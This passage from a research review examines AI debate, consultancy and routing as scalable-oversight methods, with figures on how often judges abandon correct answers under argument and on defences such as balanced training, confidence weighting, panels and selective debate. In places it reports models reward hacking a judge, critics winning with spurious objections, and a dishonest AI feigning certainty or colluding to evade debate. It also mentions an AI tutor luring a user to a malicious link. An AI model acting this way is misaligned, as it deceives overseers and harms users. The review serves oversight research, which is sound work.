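None of these experiments compared all five conditions on the same questions. Combining their results is risky because the loss rate depends so much on the model, and no model appears in every condition. Still, distraction is unlikely to be the main cause of the losses for the models tested with neutral text, and some models abandon a correct answer when they are merely contradicted.

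The full test would take little compute with models as judges, and a model can answer the same question under every condition. Detecting a rise in the loss rate from 10% to 20% would take about 200 initially correct answers per condition, which a judge with 80% accuracy would produce from about 250 questions. The experimenter should also present arguments for the correct answer when the judge's first answer is wrong, because a condition that causes many losses might produce even more corrections.

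The same test would take about 1,250 sessions with people, because they would remember a question. A smaller experiment could start by telling judges they are wrong without giving an argument, which none of the human studies in the table did. Judges with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 gave up about 60% of their correct answers when a consultant argued against them, but we don't know how many they would have given up if the consultant had only said they were wrong.

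## Protecting a judge's correct first answer

A good defence against giving up correct answers makes the judge selective, so that it rejects more of the arguments for wrong answers and still accepts most of the arguments for correct ones. The simplest defence is to make the judge reluctant to change any answer, but the judge then corrects fewer of its mistakes too.

### Why stubbornness is not enough

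Suppose a judge working alone answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. With help, it switches 15% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrects 40% of its wrong answers, so it ends up with 76 right.

| Defence | Loss rate (l) | Correction rate (c) | Losses | Corrections | Correct after help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 40% | 12 | 8 | 76 |
| Judge half as willing to change any answer | 7.5% | 20% | 6 | 4 | 78 |
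| Judge never changes an answer | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Losses halved, corrections cut by a quarter | 7.5% | 30% | 6 | 6 | 80 |
| Losses halved, corrections cut by a tenth | 7.5% | 36% | 6 | 7 | 81 |

When a judge becomes uniformly more stubborn, both rates shrink by the same factor, s, and the change in accuracy becomes

s[(1 − p)c − pl].

Stubbornness makes a net loss smaller but never turns it into a gain, because the break-even accuracy, c/(c + l), stays the same. When help causes a net loss, the judge would do best to ignore it, so there is no point in offering it. When help raises accuracy, stubbornness shrinks the gain too.

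A judge that is right 80% of the time alone gains accuracy from debate or advice only if its correction rate (the share of its wrong first answers that it fixes) is more than four times its loss rate (the share of its right first answers that it abandons). Without a defence, this judge's correction rate is about 2.7 times its loss rate, so a defence that halves the losses must keep more than about three-quarters of the corrections for accuracy to improve.

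### Telling the judge to be careful

Instructions are the easiest defence to add, but they tend to make models less willing to change their answers without making them better at choosing which to change. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. After answering, each model saw answers from six simulated peers, without reasons, and answered again. When three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, the models lost 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six gave the same wrong answer, the models lost 62.9% of their correct answers, but when all six gave the correct answer, they corrected only 51.5% of their wrong ones. The questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of this difference.

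The team then tried two common remedies. Asking the models to reflect on the conversation and revise their answers made them less willing to change any answer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced losses only when all the peers were wrong. Reasoning before the verdict hadn't reliably helped the judges in the DeepMind experiments either.

Gemma 2 9B was the most stubborn of the four models and also the worst at using advice. It resisted good advice even more than bad advice. When all the peers were wrong, Gemma gave up 18.4% of its correct answers, while Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5%. When all the peers were right, Gemma corrected 5.0% of its errors and Qwen corrected 98.2%. If unanimous peers were right half the time and never changed an answer they agreed with, the break-even accuracy, above which advice makes a model less accurate than answering alone, would be about 21% for Gemma and 51% for Qwen.

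### Training a model to resist and to accept

Training can do better than instructions if it rewards models both for resisting wrong arguments and for accepting correct ones. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models discuss trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by the number of correct answers in it and in the later turns. They then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where the model should keep its answer and cases where it should change it.

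In tests on new dialogues, an untrained Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave up about 45% of its correct answers under pressure and accepted 62% of corrections. After balanced training, it gave up only 20% of its correct answers and accepted 69% of corrections, raising the break-even accuracy from 57% to 78%. After training only on resistance, it still gave up 49% of its correct answers and accepted just 14% of corrections. In some runs, resistance-only training taught the model to refuse to answer at all.

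These tests measure losses directly, but the dialogues came from smaller models, so the answer under attack wasn't always one that the tested model would have given itself. In a second test that avoids this problem, the team asked the model a question, replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The untrained model's accuracy dropped from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the model with balanced training stayed at about 73%.

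Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the approach to academic questions and to safety questions, which have one safe answer among several options. They first recorded a model's answer. If it was right, they argued for a wrong answer over three turns, and if it was wrong, they argued for the correct one. The next table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B under four conditions, with break-even figures calculated from the team's rates.

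| Condition | Academic: l | Academic: c | Academic: p* | Safety: l | Safety: c | Safety: p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97% | 99% | 51% | 94% | 72% | 43% |
| Told to be cautious and critical | 95% | 99% | 51% | 81% | 87% | 52% |
| Trained only to resist | 7% | 14% | 69% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 65% |
| Trained to resist and accept | 74% | 89% | 55% | 14% | 70% | 83% |

On safety questions, balanced training removed 85% of the losses and hardly any of the corrections. It also raised the model's accuracy before persuasion from 72% to 89%. That is above the new break-even level of 83%, so if someone challenged every answer this way, the trained model would still lose almost five points of accuracy, compared with about 48 for the untrained model.

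On academic questions, training only to resist gave the higher break-even accuracy, but balanced training was more useful because the model knew only about 37% of the answers and so had more errors to correct than correct answers to lose. At the measured rates, challenging every answer would raise accuracy by about 28 points after balanced training and 7 after training only to resist.

Neither team trained a judge to compare two sides of a debate. In both experiments, the other speaker always opposed the model's answer, and the training and test arguments came from similar sources. A stronger debater might find arguments that the training didn't cover. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning to teach models which peers are reliable. That could help a judge whose advisers have a track record, though less so when an experimenter assigns the sides at random.

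### Weighing the first answer against the later one

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could also predict with about 96% accuracy whether their trained 8-billion-parameter model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its current answer and the alternative. An experimenter can make a similar comparison without retraining the judge by recording its first answer and confidence and combining them with the later verdict.

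Take the question of whether Venus or Mars rotates more slowly. A judge first picks Venus with 80% confidence, which is odds of 4 to 1. After hearing a consultant argue for Mars, it picks Mars with 70% confidence, so the odds for Venus are now 3 to 7. If w is the weight on the first answer, the combined odds for Venus are

4^w × (3/7)^(1 − w).

With equal weights, the odds for Venus are about 1.3 to 1, or 57%, and the judge keeps the first answer. If the first answer gets a quarter of the weight, the odds fall to about 0.75 to 1 and the judge switches to Mars. The judge keeps Venus whenever the first answer gets more than about 38% of the weight.

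Multiplying the two odds would be a mistake because the later verdict isn't independent of the first. It comes from the same judge, who already had a view when the consultant began. An ideal judge would have taken that view into account, so the later verdict would need no adjustment. The weights correct for judges who overreact to arguments. This judge moved from odds of 4 to 1 for Venus to odds of 7 to 3 for Mars, which means treating the consultant's case as evidence of about 9 to 1 for Mars. Equal weights reduce that to about 3 to 1.

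The method protects correct answers selectively only if the judge tends to be more confident in them than in its wrong ones. For example, the judge with 12 losses and 8 corrections might have been confident in eight of the correct answers it lost but in only one of the wrong answers it corrected. If the weighting reverses those nine switches, four losses and seven corrections remain, and the judge finishes with 83 right instead of 76. If the judge had been equally confident in right and wrong answers, reversing two-thirds of each kind of switch would leave it with about 79, no better than if it had been equally reluctant to change any answer.

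An experimenter can estimate the best weight using questions with known answers, but a weight that works for one group may not work for another, such as people who are confident in a false belief.

Carro and colleagues have published data that include judges' confidence before and after the debate, so anyone could test whether weighing the two answers together helps preserve correct first answers. Their own weighted votes used only the confidence reported after the debate. For now, the argument for weighing both answers is based on arithmetic.

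### Hearing a separate case for each answer

A judge may abandon a correct first answer because it tends to agree with whoever is speaking. Hearing a separate consultant argue for each answer can cancel out this tendency.

A judge might give a consultant's answer a probability of 80% when it is correct and 65% when it is wrong. If the judge hears only one consultant, who argues for the correct answer half the time, it always accepts the consultant's answer and is right half the time. If it hears a consultant for each of the two answers in separate sessions, it believes both, giving the correct answer 80% in one session and the remaining 35% in the other. The average is 57.5%, so the judge picks the correct answer.

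*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* calls this ensembled consultancy. The judge's accuracy, averaged over several stages of training, rose from 68% with a single consultant to 72% with ensembled consultancy. When the judge read both cases together, as in double consultancy, accuracy was 75%, close to the 77% for debate.

The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, had also been trained on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before that training, it agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although only half of the consultants were right.

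All these figures are for average accuracy on questions about hidden stories, where the judge had few correct answers of its own to lose. In a full debate, people judging COVID-19 claims kept far more of their correct answers when a second AI defended those answers. Nobody has yet shown that two separate consultants would protect people's answers equally well. An experimenter could test this by recording judges' first answers and then letting them read both consultants' cases, with neither consultant replying to the other.

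### Letting a panel decide

A vote can protect a correct answer if only some of the judges abandon it. Carro and colleagues took the answers of people who had judged debates alone or before a discussion, sorted them into new groups, and counted each group's majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When more confident members' votes had more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = .028).

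Weighting added less than three points to accuracy, both before and after the debate. The debate added about 19 points with or without weighting.

The vote itself may account for part of that gain, because voting magnifies whatever lead one answer has. If three people each have probability a of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

3a² − 2a³.

When the debate raises each person's accuracy from 45% to 60%, the majority's accuracy rises from about 43% to 65%. Groups gain 22 points and individuals 15, partly because voting made the groups less accurate than their members before the debate. The results for human groups cover only total accuracy, not how many groups went from a correct majority to a wrong one.

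Talking after the debate didn't help people further. Accuracy was 63.0% before a group discussion and 62.2% after it. When people discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

Neither voting rule significantly improved accuracy for groups of models. The accuracy of panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with simple voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting. The researchers had planted a true belief in some members and a false one in the rest, and which belief was in the majority varied between panels. Copies of a model that share a planted belief tend to make the same mistakes, which voting can't remove. Increasing the panels from three members to seven didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

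Forcing the members to agree made panels less accurate when most members had started with a true belief. After the debate, the majority in these panels was right 92.6% of the time, but the agreed answer was right only 81.9% of the time, so at least 11% of the correct majorities must have turned into wrong verdicts. Panels where most began with a false belief gained almost nothing. The overall figures imply that their accuracy rose from about 5% to 6%, if there were equally many panels of each kind.

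Carro and colleagues also measured losses and corrections among members who disagreed with their panel, this time without forcing a consensus. The next table shows how often these members changed their answers during the discussion.

| Panel | Correct minority members who gave up their answer | Wrong minority members who adopted the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
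| 3 varied members | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 7 varied members | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Members of varied panels abandoned correct answers less often and corrected wrong ones more often than members of uniform panels. Stubbornness can't produce both effects. The difference was clear for panels of seven but could be due to chance for panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of the varied seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3% and slightly lowered that of the uniform ones. The varied panels mixed five models and gave members different demographic personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety mattered. The test counts only changes to the answers members held after the debate, so it leaves out correct answers they dropped while reading it.

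### Letting the advisers settle their disagreement

Another way to make the judge's task easier is to let the AI consultants change their minds. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which two consultants begin with different answers. In each round, they look for the premise or step on which their disagreement depends (the crux), and then each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and the judge then reads the exchange and decides.

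On very hard science and general-knowledge questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with a standard debate. The advantage was largest when the judge was much weaker than the consultants, and in one condition it reached 27.5 points.

The mathematics shows why weak judges benefit most. Let T be the share of questions on which the consultants agree on the correct answer and D the share on which they still disagree at the end. On the rest, they agree on a wrong answer. If the judge always accepts an agreed answer, and picks correctly between two opposing answers with probability q, its accuracy is about

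T + qD.

In a standard debate, the two sides never agree, so the judge's accuracy is q, the chance of picking the correct side. Suppose that in the collaborative protocol, the consultants agree on the correct answer half the time, agree on a wrong one 20% of the time and fail to agree the remaining 30% of the time. A judge who guesses between the answers then scores 65% with collaboration and 50% with debate. A judge who picks the correct side 90% of the time scores 77% with collaboration and 90% with debate. With these numbers, collaboration beats debate only when q is below about 71%.

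Jiang and colleagues prove a version of this result. They show that the collaborative protocol does at least as well as debate for sufficiently weak judges, assuming the consultants are generally honest and their confidence is reasonably well calibrated. Two dishonest consultants could agree on a falsehood, and nobody would argue against it.

The comparison covers average accuracy and doesn't count how many correct first answers the judges abandoned. For a judge who already knows the answer, the protocol could be riskier than debate, because when consultants agree on a wrong answer, the judge loses the one adviser who was defending the correct one. Recording the judge's first answer would at least reveal these cases so someone could check them.

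### Training the debaters

Training also changes the arguments a judge hears. In the experiments on hidden stories, training debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by four points, but training consultants to persuade the judge did not clearly improve it. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before. The trained consultants seem to have quoted less, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speeches repeated quotes from their first.

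The consultants may have learned tricks that worked only on the judge they trained with. Their success with that judge had a correlation of only 0.51 with their success when another model judged, compared with 0.98 for debaters.

A more recent experiment followed the judge's errors throughout training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of roughly the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve maths problems. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's verdicts serve as the reward. They left the judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, untrained. In the ordinary version, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

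Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The researchers tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the judge's verdicts match the truth and 0 when they are unrelated to it, and which falls if the judge accepts more wrong solutions or rejects more correct ones. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

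The trained model's own accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. It reached 77.3% when an automatic answer checker replaced the judge. Debate's gain of about two points is modest, but debate also kept accuracy near its peak. This is useful for tasks with no answer key, where a developer can't tell when to stop training.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for useful explanations. Kenton and colleagues report that in similar experiments by Wells and colleagues on easier maths problems, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

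The correlation measures the judge's overall performance, so it doesn't distinguish correct answers that the judge abandoned from errors it would have made alone. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself, so it probably had correct answers to many of those it was judging. If the researchers had recorded the judge's own answers before showing it the solution and the critique, they could have counted how often a trained critic persuaded it to abandon a correct one.

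## Choosing which questions get a debate or an adviser

Routing means deciding, question by question, whether the judge gets help. It can raise accuracy without changing the judge or the help, because the judge can't be argued out of a correct answer on a question where it hears no arguments. Routing works only if the router can tell beforehand where the judge is likely to be wrong.

### The routing rule

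Let p now be the chance that the judge's first answer to a particular question is right, and let k be the cost of help, measured in correct answers. Help is worth giving when the expected correction exceeds the expected loss plus the cost:

(1 − p)c > pl + k.

Solving for p gives a threshold:

p < (c − k)/(c + l).

If help costs nothing, the threshold is the break-even accuracy. If a correct answer is worth $2 to a developer and a debate costs 10 cents, k is 0.10/2, or 0.05. This cost lowers the threshold from about 79% to 70% when the correction rate is 45% and the loss rate is 12%. The rates have to come from questions of similar difficulty.

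### The 1,000 questions again

In the hypothetical workload, the judge alone was right on 95% of 700 easy questions and 55% of 300 hard ones. The two rates given above were the same for both kinds of question. Under the rule, only the hard questions should get help.

| Policy | Questions with help | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0 | 830 |
| Help on every question | 1,000 | 807 |
| Help on the hard questions only | 300 | 871 |
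| The same, with a fifth of each group misrouted | 380 | 850 |

Sorting questions perfectly into easy and hard, and giving help only on the hard ones, adds 41 correct answers. If the router misplaces a fifth of each group, 140 easy questions get help, and the judge loses about 13 correct answers net on them. 60 hard questions also go without help, which loses about 8 of the 41 added answers. These errors cut the gain by about half, to 20. The gain disappears if the router misplaces more than 39% of each group.

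This assumes that the router makes its mistakes at random. The judge would normally be wrong on about 27 of the 60 hard questions that the router skips. If the router tended to skip questions on which the judge was confident but wrong, and the judge were wrong on 45 of the 60 as a result, the overall gain would shrink to about 10.

### Signals a router could use

| Signal | When to give help | Main weakness |
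|---|---|---|
| Judge's confidence | The judge is unsure | Skips confident mistakes |
| Agreement across repeated answers | The judge's answers vary | Skips mistakes the judge makes every time |
| AI's confidence | The AI is sure of its advice | The AI may be sure and wrong, and the judge may not need the advice |
| Disagreement between judge and AI | Their answers differ | Skips mistakes they share |

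A well-calibrated judge's confidence estimates p, the chance that its own answer is correct. But a confidence threshold withholds help from judges that are confident and wrong, which are the ones that most need it. At 95% confidence, the rule predicts that help will lower accuracy by about 9 percentage points, but if the answer is wrong, help can only do good. Helping every judge this confident would put 19 correct answers at risk for every wrong one. Skipping confident mistakes may also lose fewer corrections than it seems, because the most confident judges of COVID-19 claims corrected a smaller share of their errors.

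Poor calibration makes the problem worse. *iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2025) found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was often highly confident in its wrong answers, sometimes more so than in its correct ones.

Asking a model the same question several times shows whether its answer is stable, but a model that has learned a misconception may repeat it every time. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested this signal on 191 questions about which GPT-5-mini was unsure, using 20 answers to each. When a random question the model got right was compared with a random one it got wrong, the right one had higher agreement between answers about 70% of the time and higher average stated confidence 79% of the time. Collecting repeated answers also takes more computation, and people remember what they said before, so an experimenter would have to ask several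 people instead.

The AI's confidence helps predict whether its advice will be right. However, that confidence doesn't depend on what the judge knows, so a router that used it alone would give confident advice to judges who already had the answer. Confidence can also fail to predict accuracy where supervision matters most. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 306 transcripts and asked whether the AI assistant in each was behaving suspiciously. The model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Recalibration can't fix this, because it rescales the scores without adding information. A dishonest AI could also claim to be certain so that its answers wouldn't be debated.

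Disagreement between judge and AI identifies the questions where an open consultant could change the outcome. On the questions that Xu and colleagues used, people were right about 50% of the time and the AI 69%, and on only 8.9% were people right and the AI wrong. If these figures cover the same questions, the AI alone was right on about 28%, and both were wrong on 22%. Where only one was right, it was the AI about three times out of four, so a judge who learned only that the AI disagreed would have good reason to switch, even on questions the judge had right. Disagreement would also miss many of the questions that both got wrong. When judge and AI share a mistake, an open consultant will confirm it. A debate with assigned sides would still give the judge a case for the correct answer, but a router based on disagreement would never start that debate.

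### Debates that start only when needed

Several teams have built systems that start a debate only if a model's first answer looks doubtful. Fan and colleagues' system is meant to catch doubtful answers that the model states confidently. Gemini 2.0 Flash answers a question, argues against its own answer, and states its confidence each time. A small classifier then uses the confidence score and 41 features of the response, such as hedging words and sentence complexity, to decide whether to start a debate between three copies of the model. The team trained the classifier on two question sets and tested it on six others.

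The next table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) per question in brackets. The fixed-threshold column uses the method from *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), which starts a debate when the model's confidence is below a set level, here 0.8.

| Question set | One answer | Always debate | Fixed threshold | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams | 76.6% (653) | 81.9% (4,034) | 79.2% (1,161) | 82.0% (1,300) |
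| Academic subjects | 86.8% (764) | 89.5% (3,348) | 88.3% (901) | 89.2% (1,010) |
| School maths | 71.3% (618) | 76.4% (3,446) | 72.6% (812) | 84.8% (1,025) |
| Images needing outside knowledge | 88.3% (1,945) | 89.8% (7,803) | 88.1% (2,344) | 90.3% (2,601) |
| General images | 77.5% (2,245) | 81.0% (8,796) | 78.6% (3,262) | 81.3% (3,489) |
| School science | 86.0% (1,720) | 89.4% (6,777) | 87.0% (2,519) | 90.8% (2,893) |

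Debate raised accuracy on all six sets even when the model debated every question. Fan and colleagues' counts imply loss rates of 4% to 20% and correction rates of 41% to 67%, so the model started below its break-even accuracy on every set. The classifier kept or increased most of these gains while using 57% to 70% fewer tokens.

The largest gain came on school maths, where the classifier sent 22% of the questions to debate. The model's first answer had been right on only about 14% of those. Debate corrected 86% of the wrong answers but changed 90% of the right ones to wrong. At those rates, debate would lower the accuracy of any group of answers that was more than 49% correct, but it helped here because the classifier had picked out questions that the model mostly got wrong.

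That result calls for some caution because 71.3% is surprisingly low for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, scored 93.2% by itself on school maths in the experiments of Wynn and colleagues. The team behind the Gemini result capped each output at 512 tokens, so the classifier may partly have learned to spot answers that were cut off.

The classifier still failed to send to debate 40% of the errors that debate would have corrected on the medical exams, and about half of those on academic subjects and general images. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to short factual questions often sounded fluent and certain, so the classifier had few signs of hesitation to detect.

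In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) counted how many answers debate improved and how many it made worse. Their models read pairs of passages from student essays and decided whether one supported the other, attacked it or did neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each label a probability. If no label got more than 70%, two copies of Flash debated the two most likely labels, and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the final label.

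With that threshold, the models debated 332 of 2,407 pairs. Debate improved 84 answers and made 48 worse, a net gain of 36. When the models debated every pair, debate improved 249 answers and made 236 worse, a net gain of only 13. If both counts come from the same debates, debating the other 2,075 pairs, where the first answer was confident, improved 165 answers and made 188 worse. Baba and Chudziak suggest that the first answer to these pairs was usually right, and that a plausible counter-argument then misled the judge.

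The evidence that selective debate beats simpler methods is weaker. Macro-F1, averaged over the three labels, was 0.562 without debate, 0.561 with debate on every pair and 0.585 with selective debate. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.578 alone, so most of the improvement could have come from asking a stronger model. Baba and Chudziak didn't test the remaining difference of 0.007 for significance.

Their results also show that a small change in the confidence threshold can greatly change how many pairs the models debate. Raising it from 70% to 75% increased the share debated from 14% to 48%, probably because the first model gave many answers nearly the same probability. Macro-F1 fell, but F1 weighted by how often each label occurs rose from 0.672 to 0.680. The best threshold therefore depended on whether rare labels mattered as much as common ones.

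*Debate Only When Necessary* reports a test on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Selective debate scored 71.18% with an average of 2.53 model calls per question. Always debating scored 70.74% with six calls, and a single answer scored the same with one. If the test had 229 questions, which would fit these percentages, selective debate got one more question right than either alternative. It used fewer than half as many calls as always debating, but not debating at all would have saved more calls with almost the same accuracy.

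*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) argues mathematically for selective debate. It derives a minimum gain over a single model, and this minimum grows with the share of questions the system marks as uncertain. It also proves that, on certain budgets too small to debate every question, selective debate reaches an accuracy that always debating can't. That limit on the budget makes the second result less impressive than it sounds.

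Other systems make part of this decision after the debate has begun. *HCP-MAD* (2026) runs a debate between two different models on unresolved questions, stops if they agree, and brings in further help if they deadlock. *SVR-MAD* (2026) treats a model as more reliable if it keeps its answer after reading its peers' messages. It used up to 61% fewer tokens than the most accurate competing method and was at least as accurate. Keeping an answer can be a sign of sound reasoning, but a model that tends to stick with its answers, such as Gemma 2 9B, also keeps wrong ones.

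### Fact-checkers who get only the doubtful cases

Questions can also be routed to either an AI or a person to answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, October 2025), a Google DeepMind study, gave an AI the cases where its confidence was high and gave people the doubtful ones. It then tested which kinds of AI help made the people more accurate.

The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. The AI searched the web, quoted evidence and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

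The team accepted the AI's rating when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's vote on the other 280 sentences, where the AI was 60.5% accurate and people were 71.3% accurate. The combination scored 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. But it left 85% of the sentences without a human check, which is acceptable only if the AI is honest when it gives confident ratings.

Jain and colleagues then used separate groups of people to compare nine kinds of AI help with no help on the doubtful sentences. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters for some of these kinds of help.

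| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| Debate | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. One caption in the paper gives the accuracy without help as 69.3%, but the figures for right and wrong AI ratings fit 67.3%.

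The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people when the AI was right and misled them about as much when it was wrong. Only search results and quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, and they did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong. People apparently found the evidence useful even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Paying people for accuracy didn't stop them from relying too much on the AI's verdicts.

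Debate showed raters two complete fact-checks, one for each verdict. This avoided the harm that a single fact-check did when the AI was wrong, but it lost the benefit when the AI was right. Raters had at least twice as much to read as with any other kind of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that many ignored the debate. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

The team collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. This raised the whole system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of the increase may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again.

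A later round supports that explanation. Individual raters with no help were right on 74.1% of the doubtful sentences. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered it to 70.0% (p = .004). Routing still worked, and the combined system scored 90.3% when people got no help. The help became harmful as the judges improved, which the routing rule would predict if their loss and correction rates stayed about the same.

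### Two likely answers, or a list of subtasks

Xu and colleagues found smaller gains when they tried a similar approach in May 2026 on reading, science, fact-finding and detecting deception. On 952 test questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the best combination of AI and unassisted people was right 69.3% of the time. The difference is about four questions, and the experiment was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

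Researchers tested two kinds of help on the 122 questions where the AI was least confident. In one condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In the other, the AI split each question into subtasks, people answered the subtasks it was unsure of, and the AI combined the results into a final answer.

| Accuracy of individual responses | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
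|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Subtasks | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

Seeing two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right (p = .006) and by 5.3 points when it was wrong (p = .213). The researchers interpret this difference as over-reliance, and people did adopt an AI suggestion 61% of the time when the AI was wrong. But their accuracy on those questions didn't fall, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 12.7. People answered only 19.3% of those questions correctly without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Two answers may also have misled people less than the single verdict shown to the DeepMind raters.

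According to the paper's introduction, both kinds of help improved accuracy on these questions. But in its results, accuracy was lower with subtasks than without help, both for individual responses (26.3% against 28.4%) and for majority votes (29.5% against 35.2%), though the paper reports no significant harm.

Questions about deception account for the subtask method's whole shortfall in the majority votes. Unassisted people got 9 of those 17 questions right, while the subtask method got none. On the other 105, it got 36 right and unassisted people got 34. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to make a user click a malicious link. The AI that prepared the subtasks turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

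Better routing could have helped more than either kind of assistance. On the 122 questions, a router that always made the better choice between the unassisted people's vote and the AI's answer would have scored 53.3%, while the routers that used confidence thresholds scored at most 41.8%. The type of question might also be useful for routing. In one set of deception transcripts, people were better at detecting social manipulation, such as coaxing out an email address, and the AI was better at detecting technical threats, such as disguised links.

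### A procedure for deployment

A good first step is a pilot on a random sample of real questions with known answers. Judges first answer alone and state their confidence, and the AI's own answer is also recorded. Judges then get help on every question, including those that a router, which selects questions for help, would probably skip, because otherwise there would be no data on how often help turns confident correct answers into wrong ones. The pilot also needs a re-ask control, in which judges reconsider without help, and some judges who go straight to the arguments without answering first.

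The next step is to estimate l and c separately for each level of difficulty, using a signal that will be available in deployment. In this invented pilot, the signal is the judge's confidence, and each group has 200 questions.

| Judge's confidence | Right at first | Losses | Corrections | Net change | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 104 | 21 | 48 | +27 | ±17 |
| 60% to 85% | 150 | 15 | 19 | +4 | ±12 |
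| Above 85% | 184 | 11 | 5 | −6 | ±8 |

The margin of error on the net gain in correct answers is about twice the square root of the number of answers that changed between right and wrong. If a debate's cost equals the value of 0.05 correct answers, debates on 200 questions must add more than 10 correct answers to be worthwhile. Only the least confident group clearly meets that standard, so for now the judge should get help only when its confidence is below 60%. In the middle group, help could add as many as 16 correct answers or lose eight, so a larger pilot would be worthwhile if many questions fall in that group.

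Choosing the threshold on one part of the pilot data and testing it on another gives a better estimate of how well it will work on new questions. Jain and colleagues, like Baba and Chudziak, chose theirs using the same questions on which they reported their results, which tends to make a threshold look better than it is.

Once the system is running, its operators can look for the judge's confident mistakes by auditing a random sample of the questions that the router skips. The sample has to be random because these mistakes don't show up in the signal. In the workload of 1,000 questions, 35 of the 700 easy answers are wrong, so an audit of 100 would find about five. With the workload's loss and correction rates, help on all the skipped questions would raise accuracy only if more than about 21% of their answers were wrong. If most of the errors concern one topic, the router can send questions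 on that topic to debate and keep skipping the rest. The auditors need a more reliable way of checking answers than the judge has, such as experts or slower research. If they used the AI's answers as the key, they would miss the mistakes that the judge and the AI share.

The pilot is worth repeating when the AI, the judge or the instructions change. A more persuasive AI may raise the loss rate, and a more accurate judge has fewer errors to correct. Practice alone removed the benefit of evidence for the DeepMind fact-checkers. A simpler prompt can also change how much a debate adds, as it did for one judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments.
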